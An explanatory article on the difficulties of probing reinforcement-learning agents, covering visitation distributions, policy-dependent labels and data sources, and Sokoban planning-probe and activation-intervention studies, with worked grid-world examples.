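# Why reinforcement-learning agents are harder to probe than language models

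## Probes, policies and value functions

A probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way from input to output, to find out whether they carry a particular piece of information. If a probe can tell from one layer's activations whether a word is a noun, that information is present at that layer in a readable form. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to two 2015 papers on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language system. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed much the same method for image networks. Researchers have since probed agents trained by reinforcement learning too, but they still use probes mainly on language.

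Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of methods that use rewards to train a system, called an agent, to make a series of decisions. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that actions with good results become more likely. Some researchers expect the inner workings of such agents to be harder to study than those of language models.

### An agent in a small room

In a simple example, a robot starts in the bottom-left corner of a room laid out as a four-by-four grid of squares, and a coin lies in the top-right corner. A lamp on the wall glows red or green. Its colour is chosen at random at the start of each attempt and has nothing to do with the coin.

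The state is the full description of the situation at one moment: the robot's square, the coin's square and the colour of the lamp. The observation is the information that reaches the robot's network, which can be much less than the full state. Suppose the sensors report only the lamp and the contents of the four adjoining squares (wall, floor or coin). Then the four squares in the middle of the room all look alike. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls this perceptual aliasing. He gives the example of a robot in a maze that sees a door and could be in any of many places, each requiring a different action. Such an agent needs some memory of where it has been.

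At each step the robot's action is to move up, down, left or right. The environment then returns a new observation and a reward. Here the reward is 1 for moving onto the coin, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other move. The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A rollout is a record of one run of the agent in its environment, with the observations, actions and rewards in order. The visitation distribution is how often each state occurs in the rollouts of a given policy. If a policy takes the robot up the left wall and then along the top wall, the robot passes through seven squares and never enters the other nine.

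The value function gives the total reward an agent can expect from a state onwards, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, a reward that arrives one step later is worth nine tenths as much. For a robot that always takes the coin from the square beside it, that square has a value of 1. The starting corner is six moves from the coin, so the reward arrives five steps later than it would from that square, and the corner's value is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 0.59.

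These values depend on the policy as well as the squares. Suppose a clumsier robot, in the top row beside the coin, moves onto it half the time and otherwise bumps into the wall and stays put. The value of that square for this robot, V, satisfies V = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × V, which gives 0.91. For a robot that moves up and down the left wall forever, the starting corner has a value of 0.

### Actor, critic and the training loop

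Many agents learn both a policy, which chooses actions, and a value function, which predicts future reward. The part that learns the policy is called the actor, and the part that learns the value function is called the critic. Murphy notes that designers commonly build both into a single network. The layers they share, called the trunk, feed two output layers. The policy head outputs one number per action, which the network converts into probabilities, and the value head outputs a single number. Murphy also cites an argument that separate networks can work better, because the actor and critic need to extract different kinds of features.

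Training runs in a loop. The agent acts with its current weights and stores the rollout. The training algorithm then goes through the steps and checks each value prediction against what came next. In the simplest version it computes

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward, γ the discount factor, s the state and s′ the state that followed. Say the value head gave 0.5 for one square and 0.7 for the next, and the move earned nothing. Then δ = 0 + 0.63 − 0.5 = 0.13, so things went slightly better than predicted. Two corrections follow. The algorithm pulls the value of the first square towards 0.63, and it makes the action just taken a little more likely. (Had δ come out negative, it would have made the action less likely.)

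With a shared trunk, both corrections come out of one loss, the quantity that training pushes down:

loss = c₁(y − V(s))² − c₂ δ log π(a|s) − c₃H

Here y is the target r + γV(s′), π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gave to the action taken, and H measures how spread out the action probabilities are. The H term keeps the policy from becoming deterministic too soon. The algorithm treats y and δ as fixed numbers while it computes the update, and the designer chooses the three weights c. The first two terms both change the trunk, so a feature that a probe finds there may be there because it helps to pick actions, predict reward, or both.

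After the update, the agent acts again with its new weights and may well go to different squares. Proximal policy optimization, a widely used algorithm of this kind, makes several updates on each batch of rollouts, limiting how far they move the action probabilities, before the agent collects a new batch. Data are on-policy if the same agent produced them at the same stage of training. All other data are off-policy, including data from random play, a human, another agent or an earlier checkpoint (the weights saved at an earlier point in training). Some algorithms learn from off-policy data on purpose.

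Pretraining a language model involves no such loop, because the text is written beforehand. Given a passage, the model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the correct answer is the token that comes next in the text. A bad prediction changes the weights but doesn't change the next passage or the correct answer. In the room with the coin, however, the robot's weights help determine its next observation, and the target y contains the value head's own output.

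Murphy calls RL more complicated than training a language model, mainly because there are so many possible assumptions about the environment, the agent's internal state and the ways of updating them. He counts three processes that act on one another: the state of the environment, the internal state of the agent, and the parameters of the policy. (Language models that have themselves gone through RL blur the contrast.)

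### Fitting a linear probe

To probe the robot, a researcher first picks a concept and a rule for labelling it, for instance "the coin is in an adjoining square", yes or no. The researcher then runs the agent and saves the activations of one layer at every step, which gives a list of numbers h for each. Each h gets its label. The next job is to fit a classifier of the form

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where W and b are the only quantities that change, and g turns the scores into a predicted class. The agent's own weights stay frozen throughout. Finally the researcher tests the classifier on episodes that played no part in the fitting. Whole episodes have to be held out, since single steps from one episode resemble each other too closely. The lamp, for one, keeps its colour from start to finish, so a probe could learn to recognise the episode and get the colour right for the wrong reason.

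Because the probe is linear, it tests little more than whether a weighted sum can recover the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that low accuracy may mean either that the information is missing or that the probe is too simple to extract it.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, followed these steps with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They fitted their probes on data from 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000, which used levels from a separate set. Their smallest probes took 32 activations as input and chose among five classes, which required 160 parameters. One concept they probed for was the direction in which the agent would next push a box off a given square, which they could label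 only after the episode ended. They also fitted probes to the raw observation of the board, to see how much of the score a probe could reach without the agent's network.

A bare accuracy figure can mislead. Along the route up the left wall and across the top, the robot makes six decisions, and the coin is in an adjoining square at only one of them. A classifier that ignores the activations and always answers "no" is right five times out of six. That is the majority-class accuracy: the share of test examples that belong to the commonest class, here 83.3%. Recovery measures how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score a probe covers:

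recovery = (accuracy − majority-class accuracy) / (1 − majority-class accuracy)

A probe with 90% accuracy on the coin concept has a recovery of (0.900 − 0.833) / 0.167, or 0.4. The same accuracy on the colour of the lamp, which is red half the time, gives a recovery of (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.8. A recovery of zero means the probe did no better than the constant answer, and a negative recovery means it did worse.

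Bush and colleagues faced the same imbalance, because the agent never touches most squares of a Sokoban board again, but they handled it by reporting macro F1. The F1 score of a class combines the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are correct with the share of the class's true cases that it finds. Macro F1 averages the classes with equal weight. On the robot's route, always answering "no" scores 0.91 for "no" and 0 for "yes", so its macro F1 is 0.45 despite its 83.3% accuracy. Neither measure shows how well a probe could have done from the observation alone, so the probe's score still has to be compared with a separate baseline.

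### Decodable and used

The lamp's colour doesn't affect reward, so a well-trained robot need not act differently under red and green. But every observation includes the colour, and nothing in the training forces the early layers to remove it. A probe on those layers might well reach a recovery of 1 for the colour, even though it plays no part in the robot's behaviour.

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes in general detect correlations between activations and concepts, and that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. They would therefore use probes only to generate hypotheses about which parts of a network matter, and confirm those hypotheses by other means.

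One way to do this is an activation intervention, in which the researcher changes the activations partway through the computation, lets the rest of the network run, and observes the output. A linear probe makes this convenient because its weights for a class already form a direction in activation space, which the researcher can add to h. Researchers also add probe directions to steer language models, as *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes. In the room, adding the "green" direction while the lamp is red should not change the robot's moves. If adding a "coin to the right" direction makes the robot go right when no coin is there, a later part of the network uses that direction.

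Bush and colleagues tried this on specially built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's direction for "the agent will never step here" at squares along the short route, and a movement direction at the entrance to the long route. With the intervention at the third layer, the agent took the long route and solved the level 98.8% of the time. Directions from random probes, scaled to a similar size, succeeded 27.8% of the time, with a standard deviation of 38 points across five probes, so that comparison is noisy. The weakest result, at the first layer for routes along which the agent pushed boxes, was 56.2%, against 31.5% for random directions. These results are much better evidence than a probe score that the agent uses what the probe finds, though the strength of the effect depends on the layer and the concept.

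A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because the added vector may have been too small or the network may hold the same information somewhere else.

### The claim

In a post on interpreting RL, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, expected RL agents to be harder to reverse engineer than "normal networks". Reverse engineering means working out what algorithm a trained network carries out, which is more ambitious than probing. He still expected some progress, since these agents are neural networks and the same kinds of technique should apply. He called training dynamics "a particularly thorny issue" because an agent doesn't learn from a fixed distribution of data, and because whether an action is a good idea depends on what the agent will do afterwards. With the robot, for example, the first step up the left wall is worth 0.59 if the policy later turns right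 at the top, and nothing if it turns back.

He hedged these views heavily. He called them "fairly uninformed takes", said that his field was language-model interpretability and not RL, and warned that he was probably missing relevant work. He found it hard to say how tractable the problem was because he had seen so little research on it. He also didn't claim that probes fail on RL agents, and he praised as especially inspiring a study that used linear probes to find human chess concepts in AlphaZero, which had learned chess without human games.

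Nor is it a single claim. Nanda raised some of the parts himself, including the changes during training and the shortage of earlier work to build on, while others follow from the way probes work. An agent whose training has finished no longer has moving targets, for instance, but its policy still decides which states turn up in the data. It makes sense to test the parts one at a time:

1. The states seen. The agent's policy selects the examples on which a researcher fits and tests the probe.
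2. The labels. Some of the most interesting concepts concern what the agent will do later, so their labels depend on its behaviour.
3. The comparisons. A high score may reflect what is plain in the observation, or a lopsided mix of classes.
4. The two heads. In a shared trunk, information that predicts reward sits alongside information that selects actions, and a probe on the trunk doesn't separate them.
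5. The inputs one can construct. Nanda recommended looking for counterfactual inputs, pairs that are mostly alike but lead to importantly different actions. Changing a word in a sentence is easy. A changed game position has to obey the rules of the game, and the agent may never have met anything like it.
6. The changes during training. A probe fitted at one checkpoint meets different activations at the next, and possibly different states and targets. Nanda also guessed that training leaves behind circuits the agent no longer needs.
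7. The supply of checkpoints. Sharkey and colleagues found that the great majority of mechanistic research had covered three families, namely convolutional image networks and the text models descended from BERT and GPT. They would like the field's standard test subjects to be open, cheap to run, replicable from open training data, and available in several copies trained from different random seeds.

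## How the agent's policy selects the states a probe is trained on

A researcher who probes a language model can choose the sentences freely. The collection may be lopsided, but training the model further doesn't change it. An agent's rollouts change with its policy, which determines how often each kind of example appears in the probe's training data. Bush and colleagues collected a new dataset for every checkpoint of their Sokoban agent because its behaviour changed over training.

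### The visitation distribution

The visitation distribution has an exact definition. Let N(s) be the number of steps the agent spends in state s during one episode, and T the length of the episode. For a policy π,

μ_π(s) = E_π[N(s)] / E_π[T]

which is the expected number of visits to s divided by the expected length of an episode. The expected visits follow from a simple piece of bookkeeping. An agent in s either started there or came from some other state s′, so

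E_π[N(s)] = p₀(s) + Σ_s′ E_π[N(s′)] P_π(s | s′)

where p₀(s) is the probability that an episode starts in s, and P_π(s | s′) is the probability of moving from s′ to s when π picks the action.

In the room with the coin, the robot that goes up the left wall and along the top makes one decision in each of six squares, so each square accounts for 1/6 of its decisions. The clumsier robot takes the same route but succeeds only half the time at the last move. Its expected number of visits to the square beside the coin, n, satisfies n = 1 + 0.5n, so n = 2. Its episodes therefore last seven decisions on average, and that square accounts for 2/7 of them, or 29% instead of 17%. Although both robots pass through the same squares, the majority-class accuracy for "the coin is in an adjoining square" is 83.3% for the first robot and 71.4% for the second.

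The definition divides one expectation by another, so a researcher should pool the steps of many episodes. Calculating the shares within each episode and then averaging them gives short episodes too much weight. For the clumsy robot, this mistake gives the last square a share of 26%. Huang (2020), in *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an agent that repeats episodes of finite average length under any fixed policy has exactly one steady-state distribution. The pooled shares therefore converge to fixed values as rollouts accumulate, provided that nobody updates the agent.

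A probe's training loss is an average over this distribution:

L_π(W, b) = Σ_s μ_π(s) ℓ( g(Wh(s) + b), c(s) )

Here h(s) is the vector of activations in state s, c(s) is the correct label, and ℓ is the penalty for the probe's answer. The network's response to a state enters through h(s), and the policy enters through μ_π(s). (For a concept such as "the agent will pick up the key", the policy also affects the label c. In an agent with a critic, the critic's predictions shape the data too, through their effect on the policy during training.)

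The weights μ hardly matter if some probe gives the right answer in every state by a comfortable margin. Usually no probe does, so fitting has to trade errors in some states against errors in others. An error adds more to the training loss in states the agent visits often, and adds nothing in states it never enters.

### A key and two rooms

In a hypothetical example, an agent starts in the left of two rooms. The left room contains a key, and the right room contains a chest that opens only with that key. The door between the rooms has no lock, so the agent could walk through without the key, but after training it never does. A researcher wants to probe for "the agent has the key" and collects 1,000 states from the agent's rollouts. For comparison, the researcher also prepares 250 states for each of the four combinations: left room with the key, left room without it, right room with the key,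 and right room without it.

| Situation | On-policy states | Balanced states | A probe that reads only the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key, left room | 500 | 250 | answers "no key", correct |
| Key, left room | 20 | 250 | answers "no key", wrong |
| Key, right room | 480 | 250 | answers "key", correct |
| No key, right room | 0 | 250 | answers "key", wrong |

The probe that reads only the room classifies 980 of the agent's own 1,000 states correctly (98%). Half of these states include the key, so the majority-class accuracy is 50% and the recovery is 0.96, which looks excellent. The same probe scores 50% on the balanced states, for a recovery of zero.

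Now suppose the activations also carry the key itself, but noisily, so that a probe on that direction is right 95% of the time in every situation. On the agent's own states it loses to the room probe by 95% to 98%. On the balanced states it wins by 95% to 50%. In general, if room and key disagree in a share d of the states, the room probe scores 1 − d, so the key probe is better whenever d exceeds 5%. This agent's d is 2%. Another policy might linger in the left room after picking up the key, and that alone could push d past 5% and change which probe is best, even if the network's response to every state stayed exactly the same. (A probe that combined the two directions could do better than either, but its best weights would also shift with d.)

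The 20 states with the key in the left room are only rare, so ordinary remedies work. The researcher can weight each one 12.5 times, to stand in for 250, or collect more rollouts. Collecting 250 such states takes about 12,500 steps, since they make up 2% of all steps. Until the researcher has more of these states, any score on them is rough. An accuracy of 80% on 20 independent states has a standard error of about 9 points, and the true uncertainty is larger if the states come from only a few episodes. Still, a researcher who computes accuracy separately for each situation will see that the room probe gets none of the 20 right.

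Neither remedy helps with "no key, right room", because the agent never enters that state. A linear probe with clean signals for both the key and the room can add them and predict "key" if either the key or the right room is present. This probe is correct on all 1,000 on-policy states, including the 20 rare ones, and will stay correct on any further rollouts from this agent, so on-policy data can't distinguish it from a probe that reads only the key. On the balanced states it scores 75%, because it is wrong every time the agent is in the right room without the key.

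Like the probe, the agent may learn a correlation that holds only in the states it was trained on. *Explore-Go* (2024) describes a set of training tasks in which, along the best routes, the background colour is perfectly correlated with the information that determines the best action. A policy that learns only from those routes is unlikely to work in other reachable states, let alone against a new background. The agent in the two rooms might likewise have learned to treat the right room as a sign of the key. In that case, a poor score on the balanced states would accurately reflect the network, and the 98% would be misleading.

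### How large the effect is in practice

Allchin's preprint *When Does Reward Teach State?* (July 2026) measured the effect by probing the same trained networks on two kinds of data. Each task is a finite automaton, with a few hidden states and a table that gives the next state for every combination of state and symbol. In the parity task, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. One symbol appears at each step. The agent chooses about half of the symbols, and the environment draws the rest at random. The agent sees every symbol, the number of steps left and whether the current choice is its own, but never the state. At the end it earns 1 if the automaton is in an accepting state and 0 otherwise.

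This design has a large advantage for probing. Allchin knows the table, so the true state is available as a label at every step. A perfect agent could work out that state with certainty, because it depends only on symbols the agent has seen.

Allchin used proximal policy optimization to train GRUs, recurrent networks that carry a memory vector from one step to the next, and then trained linear probes to predict the automaton's state from the policy's features. The data came from running each trained agent for 60 to 150 new episodes at each of three lengths, with 30% of the episodes held out for testing. To check whether a GRU can hold the state at all, Allchin also trained GRUs directly on the correct states, using data from random play. These networks reached an accuracy of about 1.0, even on sequences longer than those in training, so a shortfall in the RL agents came from what they had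 learned, not the architecture's limits.

The main test covered 153 newly generated automata, each with three to seven states and two or three symbols. Each automaton had five training runs with different random seeds. Allchin counted an automaton's state as not recovered if the average recovery over the five runs was below 0.5, which was the case for 106 automata with on-policy probes. Allchin then froze the same encoders and probed them on random play, in which every symbol is drawn uniformly at random.

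| | Not recovered on random play | Recovered on random play |
|---|---|---|
| Not recovered on-policy | 102 | 4 |
| Recovered on-policy | 10 | 37 |

The on-policy and random-play probes disagreed on 14 of the 153 automata, or 9%. When the on-policy probe failed to find the state, the random-play probe nearly always failed too (102 times out of 106). When the on-policy probe did find it, the random-play probe did not in 10 cases out of 47, or 21%. The 21% is the more worrying figure for anyone claiming that an agent represents a concept, because that claim depends on the probe finding it.

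On average the agents had visited at least 93% of each automaton's states, so few were missing from the data. But they visited some states more often than others, as with the 20 rare states in the two rooms. Allchin points out that an on-policy score depends both on how well the network tracks the state and on how much the agent keeps the automaton within a small set of states. The agent's choices may also make the state easier to guess from the last few symbols.

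Counting changed verdicts can understate how much the scores move. On a separate task, in which the agent had to track a number's remainder when divided by 5, recovery fell from 0.48 on-policy to 0.26 on random play. Both scores are below the 0.5 cut-off, so the verdict would have been the same. The choice of cut-off doesn't seem to matter much, since random play gave between 5 and 10 more failures than on-policy play at every value Allchin tried from 0.3 to 0.7. Replacing the linear probe with a small nonlinear one gave 103 failures on-policy and 109 on random play.

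The correction also didn't change the study's main conclusion, which concerns permutation automata. In these automata, no symbol takes two different states to the same next state. Parity is an example. A 1 swaps even and odd, a 0 leaves the state unchanged, and the network has to keep count from the first symbol. The on-policy probes failed on 86 of the 103 permutation automata in the sample, and the random-play probes failed on 93.

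There are three reasons to expect a larger effect elsewhere. The environment drew half of the symbols at random, which moved every agent into states its policy might not have reached. Sokoban has no such random transitions. The automata also had at most seven states, so it was easy to cover nearly all of them. Finally, many of the agents were weak. The median agent among the 106 failures earned 48% of the best achievable reward. A weak agent probably wanders much as random play does, which would make the two datasets more alike than they would be for an expert.

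The comparison was also unusually clean. Random symbols appeared throughout these networks' training, so a sequence made entirely of them was not very different from the training data. A chess or driving agent has much less experience of random actions. Allchin deliberately included many permutation automata, so the 9% and the 21% describe this sample, not automata in general.

### Choosing where the states come from

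Random play is sometimes the easier test. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) fitted linear probes for facts such as the ball's position or the number of lives left in 22 Atari games, once with frames from random play and once with frames from a trained agent. One of the networks they probed was untrained, with random weights, so its features could not have adapted to either dataset. Its mean F1 score was 0.44 on random play and 0.38 on the trained agent's frames, the opposite direction from Allchin's ten overturned results. From random play to the trained agent's frames, the score fell in 15 games, rose in five and stayed level in two. It dropped from 0.51 to 0.34 in Breakout and rose from 0.48 to 0.61 in Bowling.

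The overall drop is probably because a good player gets further into most games and produces more varied screens. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Anand and colleagues discarded facts that varied too little, so the two averages may not cover the same facts, and they made the trained agent act randomly on a fifth of its steps. The score for always guessing the most common value also fell, from 0.14 to 0.11, so part of the drop may come from facts that were harder to guess. Still, the comparison shows that a fixed network's probe score can rise or fall when the player changes, depending on the game.

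Each source of states suits a different question:

| Source | Question it can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy rollouts | Can a probe read the concept in the situations this agent gets into? | Things that always occur together in the agent's play stay inseparable |
| Random play | Does the result survive without the agent's habits? | Seldom reaches the later stages of a long task |
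| Expert play, by a human or another agent | Does the network register situations that skilled players reach and this agent avoids? | The expert has habits too |
| Simulator resets | Can the probe tell apart two concepts that the researcher varies separately? | The state may be impossible in play, or lack a history |
| Mixtures | Does one probe work across all of these? | A single pooled score hides the part where the probe fails |

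Random play is a poor way to collect probe data in games where progress is difficult. Even the trained agent in Anand and colleagues' study earned no reward in Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall or Venture, so its data and the random agent's data probably both included little from the later parts of those games.

The choice of training states sometimes depends on what the probe is meant to predict. Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, tested networks that they had pretrained on Atari frames without rewards. Their data came from a public record of another agent's whole training. For a probe that predicts whether a frame brings a reward, they used 100,000 frames from early in the record, after about a million steps. For a probe that predicts what an expert would do, they used the last 100,000 frames, since only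 a fully trained agent supplies an expert's actions. Scores on the reward probe correlated closely with how well agents later played using the same networks. Frames from a beginner's play were therefore good enough for choosing among pretrained networks, which is a different purpose from finding out what a particular agent represents.

Adding even a small share of balanced states to the agent's data can help. Suppose a share m of the data in the key example comes from the balanced states and the rest from the agent. Room and key then disagree in 0.02(1 − m) + 0.5m of the states. Once m is above 1/16, this exceeds 5%, and the probe that reads the key beats the one that reads the room. Adding random actions to the agent's play, as Anand and colleagues did, helps less than adding balanced states. An agent that takes one random step in five will still collect the key on nearly every attempt,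 and may rarely go through the door without it. Counting how often each combination of room and key occurs is safer than relying on a standard rate of random actions.

The researcher also has to decide whether to fit a new probe on the balanced states. When the probe that reads only the room drops from 98% to 50%, the drop exposes a fault in that probe but doesn't show that the network lacks the concept. A new probe fitted on the balanced states would reach at least 95%, because the noisy signal for the key was already present. Testing the old probe shows whether the original result holds up, while fitting a new one shows whether some linear probe can recover the information. A paper that reports only one of these accuracies leaves the other question unanswered.

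### Can a simulator supply any state?

For many game-playing agents, a researcher with a simulator can create states that the policy never reaches. If the agent never enters the right room without the key, the researcher can edit the game's memory to put it there 250 times.

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied agents playing Amidar, an Atari game in which the player moves along the lines of a grid while avoiding enemies. They divided the game's states into those the agent reaches on its own, those only some other policy would reach, and those no policy could reach from the normal start. The first group includes only states the agent reaches with a probability above a small threshold, so a state it enters very rarely can fall into the second. To get states the agent doesn't usually reach, they took positions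 from human players, started the agent in the middle of other agents' games, or made it take 10 or 20 random moves. For states no policy could reach, they wrote their own version of the game and edited it. Editing can change one thing at a time, whereas a position taken from another player differs from the agent's usual positions in many ways at once.

Recurrent networks make this harder because their activations depend on their previous memory as well as the new observation, h_t = f(h_{t−1}, o_t), so the probe's loss averages over histories rather than states. A researcher who places a recurrent agent in the right room without the key must also choose its memory. An empty memory occurs at the first step of an episode, and episodes never begin in that room. A memory copied from a normal rollout contains traces of picking up the key, so the probe might output "key" because of those traces,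 even though the agent never picked up the key in the edited game.

A better method is to choose the actions without the agent, such as by random play or with a script that walks through the door, and pass every observation through the agent's network. Allchin's random play does this, giving the network a consistent history, though one the agent would rarely have produced itself. Witty and colleagues had an easier task because their agent's input was only the four most recent frames.

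Even in an edited state with a consistent history, the activations may not be ones the agent normally uses. Witty and colleagues measured how far the last layer's activations in edited states lay from those in the training data. The distances were largest, and the agent played worst, when the edit filled in a few line segments before the start or put the player in a random place. In these games the agent mostly stood still and often failed to complete a single segment. A probe fitted on such states would describe a network whose behaviour has broken down. It might miss a concept that is present in ordinary play, or detect one from activations that ordinary play never produces.

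This can also happen in sensible states. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023), agents controlling a simulated humanoid body took over in the middle of successful runs by other, independently trained agents. One agent that took over had a low failure rate only in states from its own runs. The other agents' states were reachable and came from skilled play, but they were unfamiliar to the agent that took over.

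How much this matters depends on how the agent was trained. One of Witty and colleagues' agents, which began each training episode with 50 random actions, earned almost twice the standard agent's reward from the human players' positions and from the edited states. In the relay experiment, an agent trained using its own old trajectories succeeded in most of the states it took over from six other agents. The simulator is therefore most useful for agents that have short memories and saw varied states in training. For other agents, the researcher can at least measure how far the activations in each supplied state are from on-policy activations, and report the probe's accuracy separately for near and distant states.

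## Probing for concepts that depend on the agent's future actions

A researcher can see whether a square contains a box by looking at the Sokoban board, but has to let the agent finish the episode to find out whether it later pushes a box left from that square. For concepts that depend on the agent's future actions, the policy determines the correct labels as well as the situations that a probe has to classify.

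### Labels that change with the policy

A concept about the present is a function of the state, C(s). Bush and colleagues defined theirs as

C(s, q, e, θ)

where s is the current board, q is a square on it, e is the list of earlier observations in the episode, and θ is the agent's weights. The weights appear because they determine what the agent does next, and the earlier observations because the agent has a memory.

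In the room with the coin, the label for the concept "the robot will enter the top-left corner" depends on the robot's route. A robot that goes up the left wall and then along the top will enter the corner, so its starting square gets the label "yes". A robot that goes along the bottom and then up the right wall reaches the coin just as quickly, but its starting square gets "no", even though both robots start from the same observation. For the concept "the coin is in an adjoining square", the two robots would have the same label in every square.

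When a concept depends on the agent's future actions, it is harder to use states from another player. If a researcher adds states from random play to the probe's data, the recorded futures reflect the random player's actions rather than the agent's. To get the right labels, the researcher has to start the agent from each added state and let it play to the end. Each of these states needs its own rollout, whereas an ordinary 35-step rollout labels 35 states.

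Probing is also harder when the agent's future actions depend on chance. Suppose the robot goes up first in 70% of episodes and along the bottom in the rest, choosing at random each time. At the starting square, no probe can be more than 70% accurate in predicting whether the robot will enter the corner. Always answering "yes" is also 70% accurate, so the recovery is zero, even if the activations encode the exact probability, 0.7. A researcher could instead run the agent many times from the same state and train the probe to predict the share of runs in which the robot enters the corner. Bush and colleagues didn't have this problem, because Sokoban has no chance events and their trained agent always took its highest-scoring action.

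### The Sokoban probes

Bush and colleagues asked whether an agent can learn to plan without being given a model of the game or a search procedure. Sokoban suits the question because the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Each board was an 8×8 grid with four boxes and four targets.

The agent was a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, a recurrent network whose memory is laid out as a grid. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them three times before each move. After 250 million steps of actor-critic training, the agent solved 97.3% of levels it had not been trained on.

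The two concepts describe single squares. "Agent approach direction" is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and "box push direction" is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each has the classes up, down, left, right and NEVER, where NEVER means the event won't happen again in that episode. The labels change during play. If the agent is about to push a box two squares to the right, the box's current square and the one to its right both have the push label "right". After the first push, the square the box just left changes to NEVER, unless the agent will later push another box off it.

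The 3,000 training episodes contained 106,600 moves, or about 6.8 million labelled squares for each concept, though boards one move apart are nearly the same. If the four directions were about equally common, the published scores for each class imply that NEVER was the label for roughly 80% of squares for the agent's movements and 90% for the boxes' movements. A probe that always predicted NEVER for boxes would be about 90% accurate but have a macro F1 of only 0.19.

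Averaging the published class scores gives these macro F1 values:

| Concept and probe input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent direction, one square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent direction, 3 × 3 squares | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box direction, one square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box direction, 3 × 3 squares | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

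The one-square observation probe is easy to beat, since the raw observation of a single square contains nothing about its neighbours. With a patch of nine squares, the observation probe does about twice as well, but still much worse than the probes on the network. The network probes gain much less from the larger patch, which suggests that the network stores information about each square's future at that square's own position.

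Probing results can depend heavily on how the researcher defines the agent's future actions. Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead, using the whole memory grid of a layer. These probes had 64 times as many parameters as the one-square probes but did only slightly better than probes trained on the observation. The agent seems to store where it will go but not when. A researcher who had probed only for the action five steps ahead might have concluded that the agent doesn't represent its future at all.

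### Changing the route

For the interventions described earlier, Bush and colleagues designed 25 levels with two routes for the agent and 25 with two routes for a box. They rotated and mirrored each level to make 200 of each kind. The table shows the share of these levels that the agent solved by the long route.

| Directions added to the memory | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
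| Agent's path, random vector | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path, random vector | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Edits with random vectors worked about 30% of the time in five of the six comparisons, so disturbing the squares on the short route is sometimes enough to send the agent the other way. The clearest result is for boxes at layer 3, where the trained directions succeeded 80.6% of the time and the random ones 4.1%, with standard deviations of 2.4 and 5.4 points across five probes. The box probes on single squares scored highest at layer 2, but the edits to box paths succeeded most often at layer 3.

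When Bush and colleagues pointed the agent or the box towards the long route without also marking the short route NEVER, success rates fell, much more for the agent's path than for the box's. The high success rates for the agent's path therefore depended a lot on marking the short route NEVER.

In another set of 200 levels, the edits improved the agent's play, which answers the objection that they only made it play worse by steering it onto the inferior long route. In these levels, a box stands at the entrance to a corridor, next to a target, and pushing it straight onto the target permanently blocks the corridor. The agent normally failed all 200, but it could solve most of them if the researchers made it stand still for a few steps first, which gave the network more updates before it had to move. Adding the right probe directions also let the agent solve levels it would otherwise have failed,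 without the extra time. The effect again depended on the layer, and edits to the box's path at layer 2 did no better than random vectors.

### Harder levels and a closer look at the circuit

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) probed a network of nearly the same design for the same kinds of concept. They objected that Bush and colleagues had tested their interventions on handcrafted toy levels, so they used the standard set of hard levels instead.

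They also edited the activations differently. Adding a probe direction p to the activations h raises the probe's score, h·p, by an amount that has nothing to do with how high the score already is. Taufeeque and colleagues made the smallest change that brings the score up to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h·p)

If α is 30, the edit adds 25 to a score of 5 and leaves a score above 30 unchanged. The researchers also set the scores of the competing directions to zero.

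The probe for box directions had an F1 score of 86.4%, and editing with it changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. The figure rises to 82.5% under a more generous count, where only one of the three alternative directions had to work. For the agent's own directions, the F1 score was 72.3%, but the edits worked only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% by the generous count. A probe for which box the agent would move next had an F1 score of 74.2% and a causal effect of 5.5%.

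The 7.1% is far below the 90% or more that Bush and colleagues reported for the agent's path, but the two tests had little in common. Bush and colleagues edited several squares, repeated the edits over many moves, and used levels with an obvious second route. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, which left the old plan in the rest of the memory, and checked the next action on levels where a different move might be a blunder. The box result held up much better than the agent result under this harder test, which fits Bush and colleagues' impression that the agent first works out where the boxes go and then fits its own steps around them.

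Labels based on the agent's future actions also reflect what it does after it has failed. Taufeeque and colleagues observed that once their agent has made a level unsolvable, it walks in circles until time runs out. Bush and colleagues' test episodes averaged about 26 moves, but a failed episode lasts at least 115. If their agent failed 2.7% of the test levels, as it did on other unseen levels, roughly an eighth of the test data came from failed episodes. Reporting scores separately for solved and unsolved levels would show whether these episodes affect the results.

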